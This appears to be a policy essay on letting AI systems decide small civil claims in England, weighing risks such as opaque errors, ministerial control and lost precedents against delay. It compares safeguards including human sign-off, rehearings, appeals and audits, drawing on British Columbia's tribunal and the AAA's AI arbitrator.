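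Horizon does show how hard it is for an individual to prove that an institution's software is wrong. Castleton needed the error logs and an expert who could read them. A homeowner who suspected that an AI system had misread a photograph would need the exact version of the model, the instructions it received and a record of what it took into account. If the court presumed that its own system was reliable, it would repeat the presumption that ruined Castleton. In a case like his, an AI judge might also give too much weight to neat computer printouts, and no one seems to have tested for that.

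A model used in every court would also make the same mistake in every similar case, whereas district judges make different mistakes, some favouring claimants and some defendants. The shared error would be easier to correct once someone found it, because HMCTS could search for every affected ruling. Horizon's faults could in principle have been corrected in the same way, but it took the sub-postmasters about twenty years to have them recognised.

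### A lesser justice for small claims

All the proposals begin with small disputes, so the people in those disputes would be the first to lose the right to a judge. The Bar Council warned in 2016 of two classes of justice, and its argument would be stronger against AI than it was against Briggs's court, where a district judge still decided. Someone with a £200,000 claim would get a hearing and a reasoned judgment from a person, while software would decide a joiner's £3,000 claim. Yet £3,000 may be a month's income for the joiner and matter more to him than £200,000 does to a bank.

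Supporters can answer that the joiner now either waits 41 weeks or gives up. They can add that businesses are choosing AI-drafted arbitration awards for their own construction disputes, which they would be unlikely to do if the process were fit only for the poor. A fair test would be whether the government and large companies accepted the same process as defendants. The courts would also have to charge no more for a judge than for an AI decision, or people with little money would have no real choice.

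In *Courts cannot be left behind in AI rush, says minister*, Rose (2026) reports that the minister Sarah Sackman fears a different kind of two-tier system, in which City law firms are at the cutting edge of AI while the courts are "stuck in the analogue age". This is a good argument for giving judges better tools, but it does not establish that those tools should decide cases.

### People who struggle online

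AI could either help or harm people who find online services difficult. JUSTICE lists several ways it could help, including translation, plain explanations of people's rights and guidance through each stage of a claim. The Law Society goes further, predicting that AI agents may identify legal problems before people recognise them and then pursue the process for them (Hilborne, 2026, *Agentic AI could become “default doorway” into justice system*). For example, an AI assistant might read a claim form that a homeowner would have ignored, explain the deadline and file a defence.

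That could reduce the large number of default judgments more than any change in who decides the remaining cases, but it would also increase the number of contested claims. Rose (2026) reports in *Birss eyes page limit for litigants in person to state their case* that judges are already struggling with long AI-drafted documents from people without lawyers, and that Birss has suggested a strict limit on the length of these documents.

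The people least likely to benefit are those who have no phone contract, lack confidence or don't realise that an official letter matters. The government's duty to support users covers problems with equipment better than problems with understanding. Where better writing wins more often, the gap between people who use AI well and people who don't use it at all could affect results as well as access.

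Little is known about whether existing AI tools help. Holli Sargeant of the University of Cambridge found 45 in use or development across civil and family justice and advice services, only seven of which had a published evaluation. The Nuffield Foundation's *AI rollout in UK justice system is outpacing scrutiny, new report warns* quotes her conclusion that the evidence "cannot answer the central question" of whether AI improves access to justice in practice. Jones (2026) explains in *Impact of AI on people seeking justice "not being measured"* that organisations measure whether the tools save time, not whether they help people deal with their legal problems. Letting software decide cases because existing tools save time would be rash.

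### Who controls the system

If HMCTS builds the AI system, chooses its instructions and pays for it, the system will belong to an agency of the Ministry of Justice. The ministry is regularly a defendant, for example when prisoners sue over injuries or lost property. Judges have secure jobs and salaries so that ministers cannot influence their rulings, but a minister could influence the system's decisions by changing a line in its instructions, and the losing party might never find out.

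Buying the system from a company creates another problem, because different companies' models can give very different answers to the same question. For Vanderbilt Law School's *The AI’s Philosophy of Contract*, researchers collected 158,388 answers from five AI systems on whether someone should break a contract for a more profitable deal when damages would fully compensate the other side. In the basic version, GPT-5 recommended breaking it every time, while Claude Opus 4.1 did so only 3.9% of the time. This was advice to a party, not a ruling, and it would not change the damages a court would award. Even so, a procurement officer choosing between the two suppliers would also be choosing how much weight the system gives to keeping promises.

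Suppliers also withdraw their products. Google retired one of the models in Suttle and Lillis's experiment before the follow-up trials, so they had to use its successor. If a supplier withdrew a court's system, a judge hearing the homeowner's challenge nine months later could not rerun it to see what had gone wrong.

The courts could avoid relying on a few companies by keeping their own copy of an open model, whose files anyone can download. Suttle and Lillis's figures suggest that the results would be less reliable. Reversing the order of argument changed 16% to 26% of results with the large open models, compared with 11% to 18% with the large commercial ones. Alternatively, the judiciary could control how it tests and uses commercial models. Ho and Martin (2026), in *An AI Playground for the Courts*, propose a secure system run by the American judiciary in which judges can try out the leading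 models. A similar system in England would let judges learn the models' weaknesses for themselves, but the courts would still rely on a few companies.

Outsiders would also need access to information about the system. Public Law Project, a legal charity, keeps a register of automated systems in government, largely because departments have published so little about them. In 2022 the House of Lords Justice and Home Affairs Committee, in an inquiry mainly about policing, called for a compulsory register of algorithms in the justice system. A register entry would be the bare minimum for a court, and people who might lose a case decided by the system ought to be able to read its instructions and test results too.

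### Fewer precedents

Small disputes occasionally make important law. Barry Beavis overstayed in a retail car park in Chelmsford and refused to pay an £85 charge. His case began in the County Court and reached the Supreme Court, which held in *ParkingEye v Beavis* (2015) that the charge was enforceable even though it exceeded the company's loss. Courts have applied that ruling to parking claims ever since. *Hassam v Rabot*, on overlapping whiplash injuries, also began as two modest claims in the County Court.

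If Beavis had agreed to a final ruling by a machine, the case would have ended there. The machine would have had to predict how the Supreme Court would answer a question that judges had not settled, and would then have applied the same prediction to everyone else. Nobody would have had reason to notice that the law was uncertain. Commercial lawyers make the same complaint about private arbitration, which keeps many disputes out of the law reports.

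The loss would be small in most cases. A ruling on the joiner's worktop binds nobody else, and settlements already remove far more disputes from the courts than a pilot of AI decisions would. The courts could also exclude cases that raise new points of law, by letting the parties object or having the system flag cases where it finds no clear authority. But the system might not recognise a new point, and the parties would often miss it too. A driver facing an ordinary parking claim, for example, would be unlikely to know that the penalty rule was open to argument.

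### What the public would accept

Vos expected people to get used to machine decisions, whereas Lord Sumption thought they would accept defeat less readily from a machine than from a human judge. British research has not settled the matter, partly because it tends to address other questions. JUSTICE reported in September 2026 that one in six people with a legal problem turn to AI for advice, but people can ignore advice, so the finding does not show whether they would accept a binding decision from AI.

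Survey answers would probably depend heavily on the wording. "Would you trust a robot judge?" encourages people to say no, while "Would you accept a free decision by AI within a week, if a judge could look at it again?" encourages them to say yes and omits how long the judge would take. A useful survey would specify the sum in dispute, whether the respondent was suing or being sued, the real waiting times and the kind of review available. It would also put the same questions to people who had recently had a case in the County Court, since their views may differ from those of people who had not.

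Even then, people might answer differently after losing a real case, so a survey could not take the place of a pilot.

### Error compared with delay

It is unfair to judge AI against a court that is assumed to make no mistakes. Nobody publishes an error rate for district judges, and the number of successful appeals is a poor substitute because most people with a small claim never appeal. The present system also produces wrong outcomes when someone with a good claim gives up waiting, even though no judge has made a mistake.

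Invented figures show how delay could change the comparison between judges and machines. Suppose 100 joiners have good claims and 20 give up because of the wait for a judge. If judges decide 95% of the remaining claims correctly, 76 joiners get what they are owed. If a machine decides only 90% correctly but is so quick that just five give up, about 85 joiners get what they are owed, even though the machine makes mistakes twice as often.

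Homeowners who owe nothing would fare worse under the machine. If there were 100 of them, and the same numbers of claimants gave up as before, the judges would wrongly order four to pay and the machine nine or ten. An abandoned claim leaves the claimant with an existing loss, while a wrong judgment uses the power of the state to take money from someone who does not owe it. Many people would think the wrong judgment worse, and the courts' rule that the claimant must prove the case partly reflects that view. It is a political decision how many extra wrongful judgments to accept in return for faster payment, and it requires real figures that nobody has yet collected.

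Delay also causes errors. After 41 weeks, the homeowner may have replaced the worktop and lost the photographs, and each side will remember the conversation in its own favour. A quicker decision, whether by a judge or an AI, might be more accurate because the evidence would be fresher. Appointing more district judges would bring the same benefit but cost more than using AI.

JUSTICE wants anyone who deploys AI in the justice system to have a duty to pause, redesign or stop if serious risks to people's rights appear. If a court had let AI decide its small claims, stopping would mean giving those cases back to judges. The court could do that only if it had kept recruiting and training enough judges to take them.

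## The safeguards of human review compared

Nearly everyone who contemplates machines deciding civil claims wants a human safeguard, but few have explained how it would work. Suppose an AI system rejects the homeowner's complaint about the worktop and orders payment of the full £3,000. The scheme might have warned the homeowner that a machine would decide, asked for consent, or excluded certain kinds of dispute. A person might have approved the ruling before it took effect. Afterwards, the homeowner might be able to have a judge decide the case afresh or appeal on the ground of error, or the only review might be a spot check that may not include this case.

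The American Arbitration Association's *Your Questions Answered About the AAA AI Arbitrator*, which covers private arbitration, gives the fullest account of a safeguard for AI rulings. An AI scheme could also borrow the detailed rules that the courts of England and British Columbia have for challenging decisions made by people.

| Safeguard | Who has proposed or used it | How detailed it is |
|---|---|---|
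| Notice that a machine decided | Vos in 2023 | A principle, with no suggested wording |
| Consent beforehand | Vos in 2026; the American Arbitration Association | The association requires both sides to opt in; Vos gave no procedure |
| Limits by value or subject | Vos, Briggs and Mrs Justice Joanna Smith | Examples such as a kettle or a parking ticket, but no sum |
| Human sign-off | The American Arbitration Association; the English judiciary, for any AI output a judge uses | In use for one type of arbitration |
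| Human rehearing on request | The English courts, for repayment plans; British Columbia until 2022 | Full rules, but not for AI rulings |
| Appeal with permission | The English courts | Full rules, written for judges' decisions |
| Audit of samples | No judge or minister, as far as public statements show | None |

The table omits the appeal to a human judge that Vos wanted in 2023, because he did not say what form it would take.

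### Notice, consent and limits

Notice is the cheapest safeguard but does the least on its own, since the homeowner still owes £3,000 after receiving a letter saying that software decided the claim. However, people need notice before they can use any of the other safeguards. It would be more useful if it listed the documents the system had read, because the homeowner might then see that a photograph had failed to upload.

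Consent protects people better, provided they can refuse without losing much. Vos (2026), in *AI in Arbitration*, told a London audience in June that he was not unduly worried about businesses choosing fully automated arbitration. He thought the bigger question was what would happen when the process went wrong, "as it surely will". Consent does not resolve that question, because a builder who freely agreed to use the software can still lose if it misreads an invoice.

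Under the Arbitration Act 1996, an agreement to arbitrate a money claim of £5,000 or less does not bind a consumer. For a claim of that size, a joiner could not hold a homeowner to a clause in a kitchen contract that sent disputes to an AI arbitrator, though two companies could enforce such a clause against each other. A court scheme that accepted a ticked box as consent would give the homeowner less protection than arbitration law does.

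Limits by value or subject determine who is exposed to a machine's mistakes, but they do not help someone harmed by one. Even a £500 ceiling would cover more than two in five new County Court claims. Limits by subject are hard to maintain once people can choose. In October 2025, Vos asked whether even an offender awaiting sentence should be able to choose a machine over a judge.

The American Arbitration Association excludes cases with live witnesses or complex questions of fact from its service. A court could do the same. It might let software decide a parking claim in which the driver admits overstaying and disputes only the meaning of the sign, but not the joiner's claim, which depends on what two people said in a kitchen. Sorting claims by the kind of evidence involved seems better than sorting them by value, because it reflects what the software can assess. Somebody would still have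 to do the sorting, and would sometimes make mistakes.

### Why an appeal protects less than a rehearing

The present rules on civil appeals are in *Part 52* of the Ministry of Justice's Civil Procedure Rules. Someone who loses before a County Court judge normally needs permission to appeal. They can ask that judge at the end of the hearing, or ask the appeal court in a notice, which they must normally file within 21 days. The court can give permission only if the appeal has "a real prospect of success" or there is some other compelling reason to hear it. The appeal court usually considers the request on paper. If it refuses, the person generally has seven days to ask for an oral hearing, although certain senior judges can rule that out if they consider the request totally without merit.

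Once an appellant has permission, the appeal court only reviews the first decision, unless it thinks the interests of justice call for a rehearing. It does not normally hear witnesses or accept evidence that the first judge did not have. It allows the appeal if the decision was "wrong", or if a serious irregularity made it unjust. It can then replace the decision or order a new trial.

Suppose a neighbour heard the joiner admit to measuring the worktop badly, but the homeowner did not realise this mattered and never uploaded a statement from the neighbour. At a rehearing, the neighbour could give evidence. On appeal, the court would probably refuse to hear the neighbour, and the machine's ruling might look sensible on the documents the court did have. People without lawyers often learn what they needed to prove only by losing, so this difference matters more to them than to a company with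 a legal department.

The "wrong" test for appeals is also narrower than it sounds on questions of fact. In *Volpi v Volpi* (2022), the Court of Appeal repeated that it would not overturn a judge's finding of fact unless no reasonable judge could have made it. One reason is that the trial judge saw the witnesses. An AI system that read only the uploaded file would have no such advantage over an appeal judge, who can read the same file, so the courts would have good grounds for deferring to it less. But courts also defer to limit costs and bring disputes to an end, and those reasons would still apply. Legislation creating a right of appeal from AI decisions would need to specify how much weight the AI's findings carry, or the courts would have to settle that question in the first few years of appeals.

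An appeal does not suspend the judgment either, unless a court orders otherwise. The joiner could send bailiffs to collect the £3,000 while the homeowner waited for a decision on permission to appeal.

The main permission rule covers decisions of "a judge in the County Court", so read literally it would not apply to a machine. Parliament or a rule committee would have to decide how parties could challenge a machine's decision, and the existing rules for decisions by court staff point towards making this easy. Either side can have a judge reconsider a repayment plan without asking permission. A judge will also rehear a court officer's assessment of a legal bill. In the Court of Appeal, a party has seven days to ask a judge to review a court officer's decision, and the review is usually on paper. It would be odd if a litigant could challenge an official's timetable without permission, but a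 homeowner who had lost a whole claim through a software decision needed permission to challenge it.

A homeowner who lost could ask for a rehearing to delay paying the winner, just as one could by refusing consent. A court could discourage this by requiring the homeowner to pay the undisputed £2,400 first, or to pay a modest sum in costs if the judge reached the same result. If these costs were too high, poorer people would stop asking for rehearings even when they were right.

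The 14 days allowed for challenging a repayment plan might be too short for someone who received a complete judgment the morning after filing a defence. Vos pointed out in June that software can decide in seconds, while people take days or months to accept bad news.

### How British Columbia changed its route to a judge

British Columbia's Civil Resolution Tribunal, the online tribunal that Briggs cited as a model, has tried both a fresh hearing and a review for error. Its figures show how much the form of review affects the number of people who use it. The tribunal's members are human, however, and people might react differently to decisions made by a machine.

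Until 2022, a party who disliked the Civil Resolution Tribunal's ruling on a small claim could file a notice of objection without identifying a mistake. The notice set the ruling aside, and either party could then take the dispute to the Provincial Court. The tribunal's *CRT Annual Report 2019/2020* (2020) records 132 objections that year, about 15% of the small claims its members had decided after hearing from the parties. A change in the law at the start of 2019 had removed the right to object from people who never answered the claim.

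The legislature then abolished the procedure. For small claims rulings from 1 July 2022 onwards, the only legal option is judicial review by the province's Supreme Court, according to the Civil Resolution Tribunal's *CRT Annual Report 2022/2023* (2023). The tribunal's *What is a judicial review?* explains that a party has 60 days to apply, has to pay filing fees, and may have to pay costs after losing. The court generally intervenes only over serious errors or unfairness, and it may send the case back to the tribunal, which can reach the same result again. The tribunal suggests getting legal advice, which it cannot give, but a lawyer could easily cost more than a claim of up to 5,000 dollars.

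The Civil Resolution Tribunal's *2024/2025 Annual Report* (2025) records 18 applications for judicial review in small claims in the year to March 2025. Members made 1,081 final decisions in such claims that year, so the rate was about 1.7%, roughly a ninth of the earlier figure. The comparison is a little rough because some applications will concern decisions from the previous year. Probably most of the people who would once have objected now look at the fees and the legal test and give up. Users may also have become happier with the rulings, or the rulings may have improved, but either is unlikely to explain much of so large a fall.

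One of those judicial reviews, *Amimer v Mills*, closely resembles the joiner's case. A contractor repaired a ceiling and claimed the unpaid balance, and the homeowner replied that the work was poor. Each side had an expert's report, but the homeowner had not let the contractor's expert into the house. The tribunal relied on the homeowner's report and ordered the contractor to pay back 3,000 dollars. The Supreme Court dismissed the contractor's challenge, holding that the tribunal could have ordered an inspection but had no duty to do so when the contractor had not asked for one. If he had been given a fresh hearing instead of a judicial review, he could have asked for an inspection then.

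Judicial review works better when the fault lies in the procedure. In another case from the same year, the owner of a unit in a shared building said the chair of the owners' council had approved some alterations, and the council denied it. The court sent the case back because the tribunal had not properly considered whether it needed an oral hearing to settle that point. The court stressed that people without lawyers may not know to ask for a hearing. An English court that took the same view would find it hard to accept an AI system that used only documents to decide what was said in a disputed conversation.

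The tribunal also reports 1,097 default decisions against parties who had failed to respond or follow the rules, and 83 rulings on requests to cancel such decisions. Members granted 73 of the requests, usually because the person had never received notice of the claim. Since nearly nine in ten requests succeeded, it seems likely that other people had good grounds but did not ask. Fewer than half had succeeded between April 2019 and March 2022. The tribunal does not explain the change, which may reflect a more lenient approach as much as better requests.

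### Sign-off in the AI arbitrator

The American Arbitration Association's service is the clearest working example of human sign-off. The association announced on 3 November 2025, a month before the date Vos gave in his speeches, that the service was open for construction disputes (AAA-ICDR, 2025). Both parties must agree to use it, and if either refuses, a human arbitrator handles the case as usual.

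The parties upload their claims and evidence. The system, which the association trained on its own past construction awards, summarises what each side has said, and each side confirms that the summary is accurate. The system then analyses the evidence, applies the law and drafts an award with references to the documents. A specially trained human arbitrator reviews the draft, changes it where necessary and issues the award, which is legally the arbitrator's own.

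Having the parties check the summary is a good idea, and an English court could adopt it even if judges still decided every case. The parties know the file better than any arbitrator. If the software overlooked the message in which the homeowner told the joiner to fit the short worktop anyway, the joiner would be the most likely to notice. The check costs the court almost nothing, but it works less well for someone who reads slowly or assumes that the computer must be right.

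However, the parties never see the draft award. Before the award is final, they can correct the system's account of what they said, but not its reasoning. They also cannot tell how much of the draft the arbitrator changed. The association could publish how often arbitrators change the result, which would be strong evidence of whether their sign-off is a meaningful check, but its public description does not include this figure.

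The association reports that in early testing the service resolved disputes 20% to 25% faster and cut costs by at least 35%. The time saving is modest for software that can draft an award in minutes. This may be because the arbitrators review the drafts carefully, or because most of the time is spent on the parties exchanging documents, but the figures do not separate the two. The association also has an AI governance committee, whose duties include overseeing the system's outputs. This is the closest thing to an audit in the scheme, but the association does not say whether the committee samples finished cases.

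A party who thinks the arbitrator just signed the draft has few remedies. For an arbitration in England, Vos suggested that the loser might allege a serious irregularity under section 68 of the Arbitration Act 1996, on the ground that the way the award was obtained was contrary to public policy. That would be hard to prove without knowing what the arbitrator did. A similar challenge has apparently succeeded in Canada, where a court set aside an award for relying too heavily on AI. Law360's *AI Use In Arbitration Faces Red-Line Questions* raises the problem of how anyone could detect such reliance when the award contains no invented cases or other glaring faults.

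### Whether reviewers really review

Automation bias is psychologists' term for people's tendency to accept a computer's suggestion without examining the other evidence closely enough. They have found it in flight simulators and in medical diagnosis, including among trained professionals. But American judges who receive computer-generated risk scores for bail and sentencing have often departed from them. A risk score is only one of many considerations, however, while a complete draft judgment already includes reasons and leaves a tired judge much less to do.

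The most relevant recent British evidence comes from recruitment. The Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), which regulates data protection, spoke to 30 employers between March 2025 and January 2026. Keystone Law (2026) quotes its main finding, that many employers who automate recruitment are "likely relying on solely automated decisions". Some did not realise this. According to Inside Privacy's *UK ICO Consults on Draft Automated Decision-Making Guidance*, many employers described their software as supporting a human decision when there was often no meaningful human involvement. The ICO's draft *ADM impact assessment* (2026), which accompanies new guidance, also refers to evidence that organisations apply human involvement inconsistently.

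Human review ought to be more reliable with judges than with recruiters, because judges have to give reasons and take an oath, and a losing party may appeal. A recruiter with 800 applications can ignore most of them without anyone complaining. But a judge with a thousand draft decisions and five minutes for each is in much the same position, and the ICO's finding suggests that the court might still sincerely describe the result as a human decision.

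Experience with the software may make reviewers less vigilant. The American Arbitration Association's *Trust in Legal AI Grows with Experience* (2026) reports a survey in which arbitration professionals who regularly use AI trusted it significantly more than those who do not. The association, which has a product to promote, presents this as good news. Regular users may have learned that the software deserves their trust, or people who already trusted it may be more likely to use it. The survey did not test whether regular users catch the software's mistakes.

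A court could test how well judges catch errors by adding drafts with known mistakes to those each judge reviews, and stopping them before they went out. Airports do something similar when they project images of fake weapons onto baggage scanner screens. Judges would probably dislike the test, and somebody independent of ministers would have to run it. But without such a test, a court that relied on judges' sign-off would not know how well its main safeguard worked.

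### Private portals and the 2025 Act

Private pre-action portals come under data protection law as well as the OPRC's voluntary standards. The *Data (Use and Access) Act 2025* replaced the general right in that law's old Article 22 with Articles 22A to 22D, and the change came fully into force on 5 February 2026. An organisation can now usually make purely automated decisions with legal or similarly significant effects, provided it offers certain safeguards.

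The organisation must tell people about the decision and let them put their side, obtain human intervention and contest the result. These safeguards are much weaker than a right to a rehearing. The Act requires human intervention "on the part of the controller", meaning the organisation that decides how to use the data. In the homeowner's case, the person intervening would work for the portal. The Act does not require that person to be independent or legally trained, to consider the evidence afresh, or to suspend the decision in the meantime, and it sets no deadline.

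The safeguards would not cover everything that happens on a portal. If software suggests that the homeowner pay £2,700 and either side can refuse, the software has probably not made a decision with legal effect. That might change if the portal appeared on an approved list and a court could later penalise the homeowner in costs for refusing a reasonable proposal. The safeguards would more clearly cover a ruling that the parties had agreed to treat as binding.

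The safeguards also apply only to individuals whose personal data the portal uses. If the joiner traded through a limited company, a homeowner who lost could insist on human intervention, but the company could not, even if it had only one employee.

The Act's safeguards apply only where there is "no meaningful human involvement" in the decision, so if a portal has an employee genuinely consider each ruling beforehand, these articles do not require it to offer human intervention afterwards. Whether the safeguards apply therefore depends on what counts as "meaningful". Slaughter and May's summary, *New ICO guidance on ADM*, explains that the regulator expects the human to play an active part, not a token one. LOTI's *Humans in the lead* (2026), written with a law firm for London's councils, says human review should be timely, meaningful and competent, and notes that other law will often require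 review and openness even where these articles do not apply.

Ministers can make regulations about what counts as meaningful involvement, if both Houses of Parliament approve. They could also use regulations to fill some gaps in the safeguards, for example by setting a deadline for a portal's response. A minister who wanted to encourage portals could instead declare that a brief check is enough.

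The rules are stricter for sensitive information, such as details of someone's health. A purely automated decision that relies even partly on it requires the person's explicit consent or a combination of legal grounds that includes a substantial public interest. This rule would apply to any portal that let software alone value whiplash injuries, because the medical report is the main evidence. It could occasionally apply to a dispute about a kitchen too, if the homeowner blamed a late payment on a hospital stay and the software took that into account.

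### What each safeguard might catch

To compare the safeguards, suppose an AI system decides 100,000 claims and gets 5,000 of them wrong. If rehearings are available on request, the losers challenge 10% of the wrong decisions, and 80% of those challenges succeed, then 500 people ask for a judge, 400 get the right result, and 4,600 wrong decisions stand. British Columbia's figures suggest that 10% is not too pessimistic, although they cover all decisions, not just the wrong ones, and people who have suffered a real mistake presumably complain more often.

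If a person instead signs off every decision and catches 30% of the errors, 1,500 people are spared a wrong ruling and 3,500 still receive one. Catching 8% of the errors would be enough to do as well as the rehearings.

| Safeguard | Assumed rates | Errors corrected | Errors that stand |
|---|---|---|---|
| Appeal with permission | 2% challenged, 40% succeed | 40 | 4,960 |
| Rehearing on request | 10% challenged, 80% succeed | 400 | 4,600 |
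| Sign-off | 30% caught | 1,500 | 3,500 |
| Sign-off, then rehearing on request | As above | 1,780 | 3,220 |
| Audit of 1,000 cases | All errors in the sample found | About 50 | About 4,950 |

A fairly careless check of every case may therefore correct more mistakes than an excellent hearing that few people request. This favours sign-off and weakens the case for relying on a right of appeal alone. However, this comparison leaves out any correct decisions that the person signing wrongly changes. If they wrongly changed 1% of the 95,000 correct decisions, they would create 950 new errors, and 4,450 people would end up with a wrong result, hardly fewer than with rehearings.

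Reviewing 100,000 drafts for five minutes each would take judges about 8,300 hours. If the losers also challenged 2% of the correct decisions, judges would have to conduct 2,400 rehearings, which would take 4,800 hours at two hours each. Rehearings would therefore take less of the judges' time in total but more for each error corrected. They would probably correct the mistakes that mattered most to people, since someone wrongly ordered to pay £8,000 is more likely to ask for a rehearing than someone wrongly ordered to pay £80.

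An audit is a poor way to correct individual cases, but it is the only one of these safeguards that measures the error rate. If judges re-decided 1,000 cases chosen at random and found 50 wrong, the court could be 95% confident that the true rate was within about 1.4 percentage points of 5% (1.96 × √(0.05 × 0.95 ÷ 1,000)). Over 100,000 cases, the system would probably have made between 3,600 and 6,400 mistakes. Narrowing the margin to half a point would take about 7,000 cases. The judges would have to decide without seeing the machine's answer, and two of them should take each case.

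An audit is less precise for smaller groups of cases. If only 50 of the 1,000 cases were tenants' complaints about disrepair, the margin of error for that group would be around six percentage points, too wide for the court to tell a good record from a bad one. The court would have to sample more cases wherever it suspected problems.

An audit can correct more than the 50 wrong decisions in its sample if the mistakes have a common cause. Suppose a fifth of the system's errors came from misreading dates written in the American order. About ten of the 50 would show the fault, which should be enough for someone to notice it. The court could then search all 100,000 files for the same pattern and reopen about 1,000 wrong decisions, including those against people who had never complained.
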